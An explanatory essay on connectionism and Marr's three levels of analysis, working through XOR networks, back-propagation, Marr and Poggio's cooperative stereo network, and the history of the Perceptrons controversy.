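# Connectionism after Rumelhart and McClelland and its departure from Marr's three levels

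## Marr's three levels and networks of simple units

Connectionism is an approach in cognitive science that models perception, memory and language with networks of simplified neurons. It became a major school in 1986, when the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues published two volumes on parallel distributed processing, or PDP. A few years earlier, David Marr, a vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had given the best-known advice on how to study a mind or brain. He held that researchers should first state what a system computes and why, then how it does so, and then what physical parts carry out the work. Many connectionists instead chose a network, trained it on examples, and only then asked what it had learned to compute. People still disagree about whether this meant abandoning Marr's scheme or only changing the order of its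 steps.

### The cash register

Marr (1982), in *Vision*, explained the scheme with the cash register at a supermarket checkout.

The top level, the computational level, covers what the machine does and why that is the right thing for it to do. A cash register adds. Addition takes a pair of numbers to a single number, and it has properties that hold however anyone writes the numbers down: order makes no difference, grouping makes no difference, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has a negative that cancels it. That is the what. For the why, Marr turned to shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the bill, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should have spent nothing overall. These are the same four properties, restated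 as demands that any shopper would make, and Marr's point was that the demands pick out the operation. (Strictly, they leave a little room. Combining two prices by taking the cube root of the sum of their cubes meets all four as well. One more demand, that n items at a penny each cost n pence, settles it for whole numbers of pence.)

The middle level, the algorithmic level, specifies how the machine represents its input and output and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. A representation in Marr's sense is a formal scheme that makes certain information explicit, usually at the expense of other information. The Arabic numeral 37 makes it explicit that the number is three tens and seven ones, while the binary numeral for the same number, 100101, shows which powers of two add up to it. Arabic numerals therefore make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to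 see whether it is a power of two, and binary numerals do the reverse. The choice of procedure depends on the representation. With Arabic digits, one can add the rightmost column first and carry whenever a column comes to more than nine, as most cash registers do, but Roman numerals have no such columns. Even with a fixed representation, there are usually several possible procedures, and one may be faster while another is more robust to small errors in the data.

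The implementation level, the lowest of the three, covers the physical parts. A child adding on paper and carrying digits may be using the same procedure that the transistors in the register carry out. McClamrock (1991) pointed out in *Marr's Three Levels* that the digits could equally be positions on a ten-notch metal wheel. Marr's favourite example seems to have been a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It runs a standard procedure for playing tic-tac-toe without losing.

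Marr described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The hardware affects which procedures are practical. A brain has vastly more connections than nerve cells, while the computers of Marr's day had about as many connections as gates, so procedures that do many things at once suit brains better. But knowing one level leaves the others largely open, and some observations can be explained at just one level. People can match any colour with a mixture of three primaries mainly because the human eye has three types of cone. Explaining the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two readings as a solid box, requires more than one level. Part of the explanation is presumably a neural circuit with two stable states, and part is that the drawing fits two different boxes.

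McClamrock argued that Marr's levels are three kinds of question about one system, rather than layers stacked above the hardware. A computer that keeps accounts has many layers of organisation (the accounting task, a program in a high-level language, machine code, logic gates), and the number depends on the computer. At any of these layers, a researcher can ask what the parts contribute to the whole, how they are arranged, and what the most basic of them are made of. On this reading, the same questions apply to a network of artificial neurons as well as to a cash register.

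### Two claims about the levels

Marr made two separate claims about the levels. The first is that nobody has fully understood an information-processing machine until they have understood it at all three levels. The second is that research should begin at the top level, because "an algorithm is likely to be understood more readily" from the problem it solves than from the mechanism that runs it.

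Neither claim follows from the other. A mechanic could take an unfamiliar cash register apart, trace which wheel drives which, and only then work out that it adds up prices and why a shop would want that. The mechanic would have started at the bottom and still reached all three levels. A linguist who has a theory of which sentences are grammatical, but no interest in how anyone parses them, starts at the top and works only at that level.

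The two claims also depend on different kinds of evidence. Disagreement about the first is largely about what one wants from an explanation. The second is about how discoveries are likely to happen, so what researchers have found by working in each direction counts for or against it, including Marr's own work on vision.

### Units, weights and hidden units

A PDP network consists of units, each of which does one small sum:

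output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the outputs of the units that feed into this one. Each w is a weight, the strength of one connection. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit towards being active, and a negative one pushes it away. The number b is the unit's bias, and f turns the total into the output. In the simplest case f is a threshold, so the output is 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) noted in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that a bias is equivalent to a threshold of the opposite sign. A unit with a bias of −0.5 therefore comes on when its weighted inputs add up to more than 0.5.

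What a unit stands for varies from model to model. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, lists hypotheses (that a certain letter is on the page), goals (typing a letter), actions (moving the left index finger), and aspects of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, however, connectionists assume that all units calculate much the same function, so differences in ability must come mainly from the weights.

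Modellers often arrange the units in layers. Input units take their values from outside the network, and output units give the answer. There may also be hidden units between them. In a feed-forward network, activity passes once from the input layer to the output layer.

The standard demonstration of why hidden units matter is exclusive-or, a task with two inputs in which the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. A single threshold unit cannot do it, and *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, a teaching chapter on PDP networks, gives a short proof. Suppose the unit has threshold θ and weights w₁ and w₂. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must come on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. It must stay off when both inputs are 1, so w₁ + w₂ must not exceed θ. But if w₁ and w₂ each exceed θ, their sum exceeds 2θ, which is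 at least θ because θ is not negative, so the last condition cannot be met.

Two hidden units solve the problem, and anyone can set the weights by hand. Connect both inputs to both hidden units with weights of +1. Give the first hidden unit a threshold of 0.5, so that it comes on if at least one input is on, and the second a threshold of 1.5, so that it comes on only if both are. Connect the first to the output unit with a weight of +1 and the second with a weight of −1, and give the output unit a threshold of 0.5. The four cases come out like this:

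| Inputs | Sum of inputs | First hidden unit (0.5) | Second hidden unit (1.5) | Sum reaching output unit | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The design extends to any number of inputs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, described it as the basic pattern of the solutions they obtained for parity, the task of telling whether the number of active inputs is odd. The first hidden unit turns on when at least one input is active, the second when at least two are, and so on. Their weights to the output unit alternate between +1 and −1, so their contributions sum to 1 when the number of active inputs is odd and 0 when it is even.

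### Patterns over many units

Each hidden unit in the exclusive-or network has a meaning one can put into words ("at least one" or "both"), but hidden units in larger networks often do not. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local representations, in which each item has its own unit, with distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items.

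Their example was a network in which similar patterns stand for chimpanzees and gorillas. Suppose someone adjusts the weights so that the chimpanzee pattern leads to the conclusion "likes onions". The gorilla pattern now tends to lead to the same conclusion, because the two patterns share many active units. If later training adds that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections affect the part of the pattern common to all apes, and the liking for onions stays tied to the part specific to chimpanzees. A local scheme needs an extra mechanism to get this effect. However, the same overlap causes interference when the items are unrelated.

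In some networks the connections also run in loops, and the units keep updating one another until the network settles into a state that no longer changes. Hinton and colleagues used this to model memory. A modeller switches on part of a pattern (actor, intelligent, politician), and the active units switch others on or off until the network reaches a stable pattern, ideally the one for the person who fits the description. An inactive pattern exists only in the weights, which also hold all the other patterns. As a result, there is no sharp line between recalling something and plausibly reconstructing it. Hinton and colleagues welcomed this because they saw the same thing in people.

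### Training by back-propagation

Setting weights by hand is practical for two inputs, but for most tasks nobody knows in advance what the hidden units should respond to. Rumelhart and colleagues explained in 1985 that there was a simple, guaranteed learning rule for problems that need no hidden units, but no equally powerful rule for problems that do. They proposed back-propagation to train networks with hidden units.

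It goes as follows. The modeller starts with small random weights, presents an input, and computes the activity of each layer in turn up to the output. This is the forward pass. Next the modeller compares each output with the desired one, squares the differences and adds them up. Half that sum, over all the training examples, is the error, E. Training consists of many small changes to the weights, each of which should bring E down, and the rule for every weight w in the network is

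Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error would rise if w rose slightly, ε is a small positive number that sets the step size, and the minus sign makes w change in the direction that reduces the error.

The backward pass finds ∂E/∂w for weights deep inside the network, where it is hard to calculate. It starts at the output units, where one can directly calculate the derivative of the error with respect to each unit's total input, meaning how the error would respond to a small change in that input. A hidden unit affects the error only through the units it feeds, so one calculates its derivative from theirs. One multiplies each of their derivatives by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's output at its current input. The calculation repeats layer by layer towards the input. For each weight, ∂E/∂w is the receiving unit's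 derivative times the sending unit's activity. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

The starting weights have to be random because, if they were all equal, every hidden unit would get the same correction each time and the units could never learn to do different things. The function f also has to be smooth. A threshold is flat everywhere except at the jump, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the error, and the method has no slope to follow. The exclusive-or network above therefore cannot be trained this way as it stands. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−total), which is a smooth version of the threshold.

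Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times. They had first drawn up a solution by hand, with direct connections from the inputs to the output and a single hidden unit that detects "both inputs on" and switches the output off. After 558 sweeps through the four cases, one network had learned a different solution, in which the hidden unit came on when *neither* input was on. They called it a sort of mirror image of their own design. The output unit had a bias of 6.3, a weight of −4.2 from each input and a weight of −9.4 from the hidden unit. With one input on, the total is about 6.3 − 4.2 = 2.1, which the logistic function turns into roughly 0.9. With both on, it is about −2.1, which gives roughly 0.1. With neither on, the hidden unit becomes active and its large negative weight lowers the output. The targets were 0.1 and 0.9 because the logistic function never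 quite reaches 0 or 1.

The method is not guaranteed to find the best weights. It can stop in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though much better weights exist elsewhere. This happened twice in the exclusive-or runs, both times in a network with two hidden units that ended up giving 0.5 for two of the four cases. Two failures is a good record, but exclusive-or is a tiny problem. Rumelhart and colleagues also wrote in 1986 that the procedure in its current form was "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

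### One network at three levels

Marr's three questions have straightforward answers for the hand-set exclusive-or network.

At the computational level, the network computes exclusive-or, giving 1 when exactly one input is 1. Like addition, exclusive-or has no purpose until it is put to some use, such as controlling a staircase lamp with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. It seems reasonable to require that the lamp be off when both switches are down, and that flipping either switch always change it. If both switches start down, flipping either one must then turn the lamp on, and flipping the other must turn it off again. Exclusive-or is the only function that meets both requirements, much as Marr's requirements for a shop bill lead to addition.

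At the algorithmic level, the network counts its active inputs, representing the number by how many hidden units are on, and subtracts the second hidden unit's activity from the first's. This is one of several possible procedures, and the trained network uses another that doesn't involve counting. Its output is in effect on by default, and two separate influences turn it off, one when both inputs are on and the other when neither is.

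The choice is just as wide at the implementation level. The networks of 1985 were simulations on digital computers, and the table above is an implementation in pencil and paper. Transistors could also be used, and possibly nerve cells. Two changeover switches and some cable compute the same function by yet another procedure.

So nothing about networks as such puts them outside Marr's scheme. Nor is this a peculiarity of toy examples. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, described connectionist models in the same terms, with units and weighted links at the lowest level and, for some of them, constraint satisfaction at the highest: the network finds the state that best fits many demands at once. (Whether units belong at the lowest level or the middle one is a separate quarrel.)

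The example favours Marr's order of work, though, because anyone who sets weights by hand must already know the task and the procedure. In the exclusive-or runs, the modellers still knew all four cases of the function, but training supplied the procedure. With an ability such as reading, the modeller has only a sample of the function, in the form of training examples, and may have no explanation of why people compute that function rather than another. The modeller can build the network first, and may describe the top level only later or never.

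Before the PDP volumes appeared, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) wrote in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* that they were not sure they agreed with all of Marr's analysis, but they accepted that each level has its place. They held that a procedure must at least roughly compute the function specified at the top level, and that it must run in the time and on the kind of hardware that people have. They had "no quarrel" with starting from the top level as a strategy, though they had "proceeded in a different way", and they wrote that their own model contained an "implicit" computational theory.

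By their own account, connectionists kept the first of Marr's claims and chose not to act on the second. In December 2025, Robert Worden accused them of rejecting the levels themselves. Whether the change after 1986 was one of doctrine or of working order depends on what modellers do with the theory implicit in a trained network. If they go on to work out what the network computes and why, they have changed only the order of the work. If they stop once the network fits the data, the theory stays implicit and they have dropped the top level, whatever they profess.

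## Marr's case for starting with the task: depth from two eyes

Marr argued mainly from experience for his second claim, that research should begin at the computational level. His main example in *Vision* is stereopsis, the ability to see depth by comparing the views from two eyes. Marr worked on it for several years, much of the time with Tomaso Poggio of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. Shimon Ullman, a student and later a colleague of Marr's, recalled in a foreword to the book that the idea of a computational theory took shape partly during this work, so the example is not quite an independent test of the claim.

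### Thinking in similes

Marr put his argument most bluntly in *In Defense of the Approach*, the dialogue with an imaginary objector that closes *Vision*. He held that people who think in terms of neurons or mechanisms tend to think "too imprecisely, in similes". They become so fascinated by the mechanism that they believe they understand the task well enough to build machinery for it. But the machinery usually computes the wrong function, because nobody has worked out what the right one is. So one should state the task exactly before proposing a mechanism.

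Marr compared the alternative to trying to understand flight by studying feathers. Aerodynamics explains what feathers are for, which studying feathers alone does not. Later in the dialogue, he returned to the comparison and described would-be aviators who built imitation wings and flapped them, making real progress only once they understood how an airfoil produces lift. In that story, however, the building came before the theory. When the objector asked whether there were rules for doing this successfully, Marr replied that he didn't think so, and that it is "perfectly natural to get it wrong first". The comparison is good support for the claim that full understanding needs the top level, but weaker support for starting there.

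Marr aimed the argument at psychologists as well as vision researchers. One of his targets was 1974 work on long-term memory by Donald Norman and David Rumelhart (later a co-editor of the PDP volumes). They explained memory with what they called an active structural network. Marr thought this so general that it had no theoretical content, because Norman and Rumelhart could report that an association seemed to exist but could not name a problem whose solution required memory to be organised that way. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, wrote that Marr stressed the computational level "not because it is the most important" but because others had neglected it.

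### Sixteen possible matches

An object's image falls at slightly different places in the two eyes, and the difference, called disparity, depends on how far away the object is. The brain can work out the depth with simple geometry once it knows which mark in the left image corresponds to which mark in the right, but finding those matches is the hard part.

In 1960 Bela Julesz showed how hard it can be to match the images from the two eyes. He had a computer fill a grid with random black and white dots, then make a copy in which a central square was shifted slightly to the left and the gap filled with new random dots. Each grid looks like noise on its own, but when each eye views a different one, a square appears to float in front of the background. Neither image contains recognisable shapes, so people must be able to match the two without first recognising anything. Marr took this as proof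 that stereopsis is a separate module that researchers can study by itself.

If each eye sees a row of four evenly spaced dots, any dot in the left eye's view could match any dot in the right eye's, which gives sixteen possible matches. People see four of them, as a row of dots all at the same distance. Marr and Poggio called the other twelve false targets. Requiring each dot to have exactly one partner still leaves 24 ways to pair them. One of these matches the left eye's dots with the right eye's in reverse order and would look like a line of dots receding from the viewer, which nobody ever sees.

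A natural suggestion is that the brain matches larger shapes first and then their parts. Marr thought that something like this does happen, but objected that the suggestion is only a mechanism and leaves open why it should work. His own question was what it is about the physical world that makes the problem solvable. He relied on two facts. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time. And matter holds together in objects, whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. From these he derived three rules for matching:

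- Compatibility: two marks can match only if the same physical marking could have produced both. In a random-dot stereogram, black dots match only black dots.
- Uniqueness: almost always, a mark in one image matches at most one mark in the other.
- Continuity: disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because the edges of objects take up only a small part of an image.

Marr also wanted to show that these rules are sufficient, so that any matching that obeys them must be the true one. The proof is simplest for dots. Suppose that a fraction v of the positions in each image have a dot. At the true disparity, each dot lines up with its partner, so there are matches at a fraction v of the positions. At a wrong disparity, matches occur only where two unrelated dots happen to line up, which is a fraction v² of the positions. With dots at a tenth of the positions, a patch of 100 positions has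 about ten matches at the true disparity and about one at each wrong disparity. With dots at half the positions, the numbers are about 50 and 25, a smaller contrast but still clear if the patch is large enough. So if the disparity changes slowly enough for such patches to exist, only one matching can obey all three rules, and it must be the true matching because that one obeys them. Marr asked for a density of at least about 2% and admitted that he was leaving out some subtleties.

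This is Marr's computational theory of stereopsis, and it has lasted. Edelman (2012) noted in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined* that its assumptions had seemed ad hoc but later turned out to correspond to a term in regularization, a standard mathematical method. Regularization picks one solution out of many by adding a penalty for those that violate a general expectation, such as smoothness.

### A network built from the rules

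Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, turned the rules into a network of threshold units. There is one unit for each possible match, so each unit stands for a position (x, y) and a disparity d. It should end up at 1 if the match is correct and at 0 if it is false. Nearby units with the same disparity excite one another, which implements continuity. Units on the same line of sight from either eye inhibit one another, which implements uniqueness, since they stand for rival partners of a single dot. All units update repeatedly by the rule

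Cₜ₊₁(x, y, d) = σ[ sum of Cₜ over S − ε × (sum of Cₜ over O) + C₀(x, y, d) ]

Cₜ is a unit's state after t rounds, S is the set of neighbours at the same disparity, O is the set of rivals along the two lines of sight, and ε is the strength of the inhibition. The initial state, C₀, enforces the compatibility constraint because it is 1 wherever two dots could match and 0 elsewhere. σ is a threshold function.

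The four-dot example can be worked by hand. Suppose each unit receives support from all the others at its own depth, ε is 1/3, and the threshold is 1.5. These numbers suit the example and are not Marr and Poggio's. At first all sixteen units are on. Each has six active rivals, three on each of its two lines of sight, so each receives inhibition of 6 × 1/3 = 2. The units differ only in how much support they get.

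| Possible matches | Number of units | Support | Inhibition | Initial match | Total | New state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the correct depth | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One step nearer or farther | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two steps | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

After one round only the four correct matches are left. The second round changes nothing, so the network has settled. Each correct match has a total of 3 − 0 + 1 = 4 and stays on. Each false match has no support and two active rivals, so its total is 0 − 2/3 + 1 = 1/3 and it stays off. The network would switch off all four matches in the receding line of dots, because they lie at different depths and give one another no support, leaving each with a total of 1.

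Marr and Poggio's simulations used two-dimensional images, seven disparities, a supporting neighbourhood five positions across, a threshold of 3 and an inhibition strength of 2. In one stereogram, with dots at half the positions, the hidden surface was shaped like an upside-down wedding cake. The network began in disorder and had found the shape by the fourteenth round. The same settings worked at densities down to somewhat below 10%, though more slowly. For a stereogram with a density of 5%, Marr and Poggio let the threshold adjust to the overall level of activity. The network then filled in the empty areas between the dots to form a surface, much as people do, though people see cleaner edges. In another test, the two images agreed along the border of a square but not at its centre. People see the centre shimmer, and the network never became stable there.

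The network received the positions of the dots directly, so it did not have to find marks in a real picture. Marr later acknowledged that nobody had shown that any algorithm of this type, including his own, worked on natural images.

So Marr did not object to networks of simple units. His stereo network does not learn, and its connections need no interpretation because each implements one of the rules. A connectionist who trained a network on stereo images, as some later did, would have to work out from the weights whether it had learned anything like the uniqueness rule.

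### What the other models computed

Several other researchers had proposed models of stereopsis, most of them networks that settle, and *Vision* goes through them one by one. Marr said in the dialogue that nobody had formulated the problem precisely at the top level and that almost all the networks "computed the wrong thing".

The most common fault was a wrong version of uniqueness. In Dev's 1975 network, units for different depths at the same retinal position inhibited one another. The inhibition therefore ran straight out from the viewer, between the two eyes' lines of sight, so the network allowed only one surface in any direction. Marr's counterexample was a shallow lake, where one can see the surface and the bottom in the same direction. The correct rule applies to each visible mark, which lies either on the surface or on the bottom. Sugie and Suwa's 1977 model had the same wrong rule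 and only part of continuity. Nelson gave no precise algorithm in 1975 but seemed to Marr to intend the same rule. Hirai and Fukushima's 1976 network had the correct version of uniqueness, but it favoured solutions with smaller disparities in place of continuity.

Among older models, Julesz's AUTOMAP program of 1963 looked for clusters of matches, which amounts to using continuity, but it did not enforce uniqueness. Sperling's 1970 model compared patches of grey in the two images without specifying their size. Marr rejected comparing raw grey levels because a point in an image need not correspond to one point in the world. Marr and Poggio's 1976 example was a goldfish in a bowl, where light from the fish and from the glass can reach the same point in the image.

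The remaining model, also by Julesz, is awkward for Marr's case. Julesz imagined two arrays of compass needles, one for each eye, with springs joining the tips of neighbouring needles. A needle can point in only one direction, which gives uniqueness, and the springs pull neighbours into line, which gives continuity. Marr conceded that this model came closest to meeting his requirements. Yet Julesz had arrived at it by using an analogy to think about a mechanism, without analysing the task in Marr's sense.

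The survey calls for caution for other reasons too. Two of the models date from 1976 and 1977, so they are hardly forerunners of the Marr and Poggio network. The lake shows that Dev's rule is false in general, but not how often her network would fail on ordinary scenes without transparent surfaces. Marr and Poggio wrote in 1976 only that it "apparently" failed to give a satisfactory algorithm, and their article reports simulations only of their own network. Sejnowski (1991), in *David Marr*, was more generous to the predecessors, writing that Dev and Nelson had anticipated the network's simple design. He thought the article was a landmark because of Marr and Poggio's interpretation of the constraints and their convincing demonstration.

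The survey does show how useful it is to state the task when criticizing models. Once Marr had the three rules, he could identify exactly what each model lacked. But the rules would have been just as useful to someone who built a network first and derived them later.

### Why the network settles

Marr and Poggio's theory of the task did not explain why their network should ever stop changing. In 1978 they and Palm published a mathematical analysis showing that the network converges for a wide range of settings. According to Sejnowski, though, people who had tried to analyse the equations concluded that they were as hard as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules produce very complicated behaviour. In 1982 John Hopfield pointed out that networks like this one are a special case because their connections are symmetric, meaning that any two units affect each other equally strongly.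 Any such network has an energy, a number that cannot increase as the units update.

For the four-dot network the energy is

E = −S + I/3 + N/2

where S is now the number of pairs of active units at the same depth, I is the number of active pairs that share a line of sight, and N is the number of active units. Switching a unit on lowers E exactly when its total is above the threshold of 1.5. So if the units update one at a time, E keeps falling until no unit has reason to change. (If all the units update at once, as in the table, some symmetric networks alternate between two states for ever.) The starting state, with every match switched on, has an energy of 10. The receding line has an energy of 2, a network with everything off has 0, and the correct solution has −4.

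Hopfield's result guarantees that the network will come to rest, but not that it will reach the right answer. The four-dot network can also rest at an energy of −3.5, with three false matches at a neighbouring depth switched on alongside the four correct ones. Whether it gets stuck there depends on the strength of the inhibition and the order in which the units update. Designers have to choose settings that make the resting states solutions, and they can do that only if they know what counts as a solution, which supports Marr's case. But Hopfield's insight came from studying a class of mechanisms without a particular task in mind, and it explained something about Marr's network that the analysis of stereopsis had left open. Sejnowski added that the network's way of satisfying constraints inspired connectionist models of vision.

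Marr had set a harsh standard for such theories in 1975. Poggio (2021), in *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, quoted his remark that a neural net theory "is of no value" unless it has close ties to the known anatomy and physiology of part of the brain and makes unexpected, testable predictions. Poggio thought this was perhaps somewhat exaggerated. The 1976 network is a borderline case. It did not model any particular part of the brain, and the article described the problem it addressed as not directly related to how the brain extracts disparity. But it did predict that, if the brain worked this way, it should have many units sharply tuned to different disparities and arranged in layers, with excitation within a layer and inhibition between layers along the two lines of sight.

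### The second algorithm

Marr and Poggio abandoned the network as a model of human vision within three years, partly because of its speed. A nerve cell signals a quantity by how often it fires, and Marr estimated that representing a quantity even to one part in ten takes at least 50 milliseconds. The network needed at least four rounds to solve a stereogram, so it would take at least 200 milliseconds, which he considered too slow. The fourteen rounds for the wedding cake would take 700 milliseconds. Marr admitted that the argument was "not compelling", but it made him sceptical of any process that has to repeat the same loop many times.

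The other reasons came from experiments. Marr and Poggio (1979), in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, listed findings that the network and others like it could not explain. Eye movements seem to matter for human stereo vision, but the network can in principle work without them. Some people still see depth when one image is 15% larger than the other, or badly out of focus. With their eyes held still, people can fuse images only over a range of disparities so small that elaborate competition among false matches hardly seems necessary. There was also evidence that the brain sorts disparities into a few broad pools (such as nearer and farther than the point the eyes are fixed on), whereas the network needs many finely tuned units.

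The replacement mostly avoids false matches instead of eliminating them. It first passes each image through filters of four sizes, the largest of which leave only coarse detail. It then marks where the filtered signal crosses zero, which roughly corresponds to edges. After a coarse filter, similar edges lie far apart, so a search that extends no farther than half the width of the filter's central region has less than a 5% chance of finding a false match. The coarse matches then guide eye movements that align the two images closely enough for the finer filters to work the same way over a smaller range. A temporary memory of the visible surfaces, which Marr called the 2½-D sketch, stores the results as they come in. Eric Grimson programmed a version with three filter sizes and tested it on a dense stereogram with a hidden square. It mismatched fewer than one point in a thousand, all at the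 square's borders.

The change of algorithm is probably the best evidence for Marr's view. Marr and Poggio's 1979 article kept uniqueness and continuity in its theory of the task, as in 1976, but dropped the network built to enforce them. Still, to choose between the two algorithms they needed facts about eye movements, blurred images and nerve cells, which the theory of the task could not have supplied.

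The first algorithm also came partly from a 1967 experiment by Fender and Julesz. They showed that once people have fused two images, the images can be pulled up to two degrees apart before the fusion breaks, but must then be brought much closer together before it returns. Networks that settle have this kind of stickiness, and Marr explained that this was why everybody working on the problem, including himself and Poggio, had been looking for one. He later decided that the search had been "not very sensibly" motivated, because the stickiness extended far beyond the range in which matching occurs and was more likely due to a memory that stores the matches. So Marr and Poggio had also let a favourite mechanism guide them, even while they were doing the top-level analysis that Marr recommended as the remedy for this.

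### The poor man's version

The hardest question in the dialogue is about what neurons can do. The objector suggests that there might be two theories of some ability, one far better than the other, and that networks of neurons might have no easy way of carrying out the better one but manage the poorer one very well. Any effort spent on the better theory would then be wasted.

Marr agreed that this could happen and thought it probably already had with shape from shading. The brightness of a patch of surface depends partly on its tilt relative to the light, so shading carries information about shape. Berthold Horn had worked out equations for recovering the shape, and a computer can solve them in simple cases. Marr said he would not be surprised if they were unreasonably difficult for networks of neurons to solve. People are rather poor at judging shape from shading, and he suspected that they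 rely on simplistic assumptions that are often false. He still doubted that Horn's effort was misplaced, because discovering which "poor man's version" people use probably requires the full theory as background.

That is a fair defence of Horn, but it concedes a lot. Marr had faulted other modellers for building machines that computed the wrong function. If people use a simplified version of the ideal theory, someone who starts with the task, works out the ideal and attributes it to the brain makes the same mistake. Knowing the ideal makes the shortcomings of human performance easier to see, but there may be many simplified versions, and choosing among them takes evidence about how people perform and what neurons can do. Training a network on shading, as later modellers did, is one way to look for such a version, though researchers then have to find out what the network has learned.

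Edelman made a similar distinction. He argued that giving the computational level priority may help in understanding how vision can be done, but that anyone who wants to know how a particular animal does it is always better off letting findings about the hardware influence the computational theory. In 2021, Poggio did not believe that the levels strictly apply to the brain. He recalled that the discussion of levels in *Vision* grew out of an argument he and Werner Reichardt had made about the fly's visual system, and that the two had called for studying a nervous system at all levels at once.

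Marr expected his approach to fail on systems that are not modular, where too many influences interact to ignore most of them. His example was protein folding. Stereopsis is at the other extreme, because Julesz had isolated it and geometry determines the right answer. Marr was less sure about language. He thought syntax was nearly a module and was confident that there were others, but he saw few hints of what they might be.

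## How cognitive modelling turned to networks in the 1980s

Marr is now the standard authority for studying the task before the mechanism, but his first models were networks that learn. While at Cambridge, he published theories of the cerebellum in 1969, the neocortex in 1970 and the hippocampus in 1971. The cerebellum model learns from an outside signal that acts as a teacher, and Sejnowski pointed out that modellers would now call this supervised learning. The hippocampus model has no teacher, and its output units compete with one another instead. In the neocortex model, the brain forms categories by recruiting new cells to stand for regularities in its input. Marr told Sejnowski in 1975 that he was prouder of the neocortex paper than of his other early papers.

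For the cerebellum, at least, Marr started from a known wiring diagram and asked what it could do, an order of work he later advised against. He had very little computing power and ran no simulations. Sejnowski thought nobody could judge Marr's neocortex model until someone simulated it.

In *Vision*, Marr explained why he had changed course. Even finding a nerve cell that responded only to one's grandmother, he wrote, would not explain why the brain has such a cell or how it builds one. In 1973 he moved to the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. His 1974 paper on how the retina might work out the lightness of a surface still matched the computation to particular cells, but later recordings did not confirm its predictions. After that, his papers on vision relied less and less on anatomy. Marr died of leukaemia in November 1980, aged 35, two years before *Vision* appeared and six years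 before the PDP volumes. Sejnowski warned against reading Marr's remarks on the independence of the levels without knowing how he worked, because biological facts appear on almost every page of *Vision*.

### The perceptron book

By the time Marr reached MIT, learning networks were out of favour, partly because of *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by two of his new colleagues, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. The book was about a type of network that Frank Rosenblatt had invented in the late 1950s. Rosenblatt had also developed the guaranteed learning rule for networks without hidden units, as Thomas and McClelland explain in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*. In the version Minsky and Papert analysed, each fixed detector responds to part of a grid of points and feeds a single threshold unit. They proved that such a machine needs an impractically large number of detectors for some tasks, such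 as telling whether the number of active points is odd or whether a figure is all in one piece.

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, called Minsky and Papert's analysis elegant and "perfectly correct", but pointed out that it does not cover networks with more layers or with loops. Minsky and Papert had acknowledged this and given two reasons for not pursuing larger networks. One was that such networks are too unrestricted to be interesting, since anyone can build a universal computer out of threshold units. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that symbolic programming languages are no more restrictive, and that what matters is which procedures are natural for a given kind of machine. The other reason was that nobody knew how to train hidden units, which was no longer true by 1986.

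The book and the early successes of symbolic artificial intelligence (which applies rules to symbols) persuaded many researchers that networks had no future. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) retells the connectionists' version of these events as a fairy tale. Two sister sciences, one building minds from networks and the other from computer programs, get on well until Lord DARPA, who represents the US Defense Department's research agency, arrives with money. The jealous programming sister sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill the network sister, Snow White. They return with a pig's heart instead of hers, meaning that their proofs apply only to one-layer networks.

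Papert admitted to some hostility, partly because money and effort were going into practical applications he considered misguided. But he wrote that more than half of *Perceptrons* is about things perceptrons do surprisingly well. He and Minsky had wanted to know which tasks suit this kind of machine and why. Colleagues who only wanted to know whether networks were good or bad took the answer to mean that networks had no future. So Papert, like Marr, thought the field focused too much on mechanisms and too little on tasks.

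In 1989, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, argued that evidence alone never ends a scientific controversy, because people can always interpret it differently. One side wins by gathering allies and resources, and its technical superiority is a result of winning rather than the cause. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, applied this argument to the proofs. In his view, they came to count as the end of neural networks because symbolic artificial intelligence was becoming an institution with its own funding and authority. After networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the official history.

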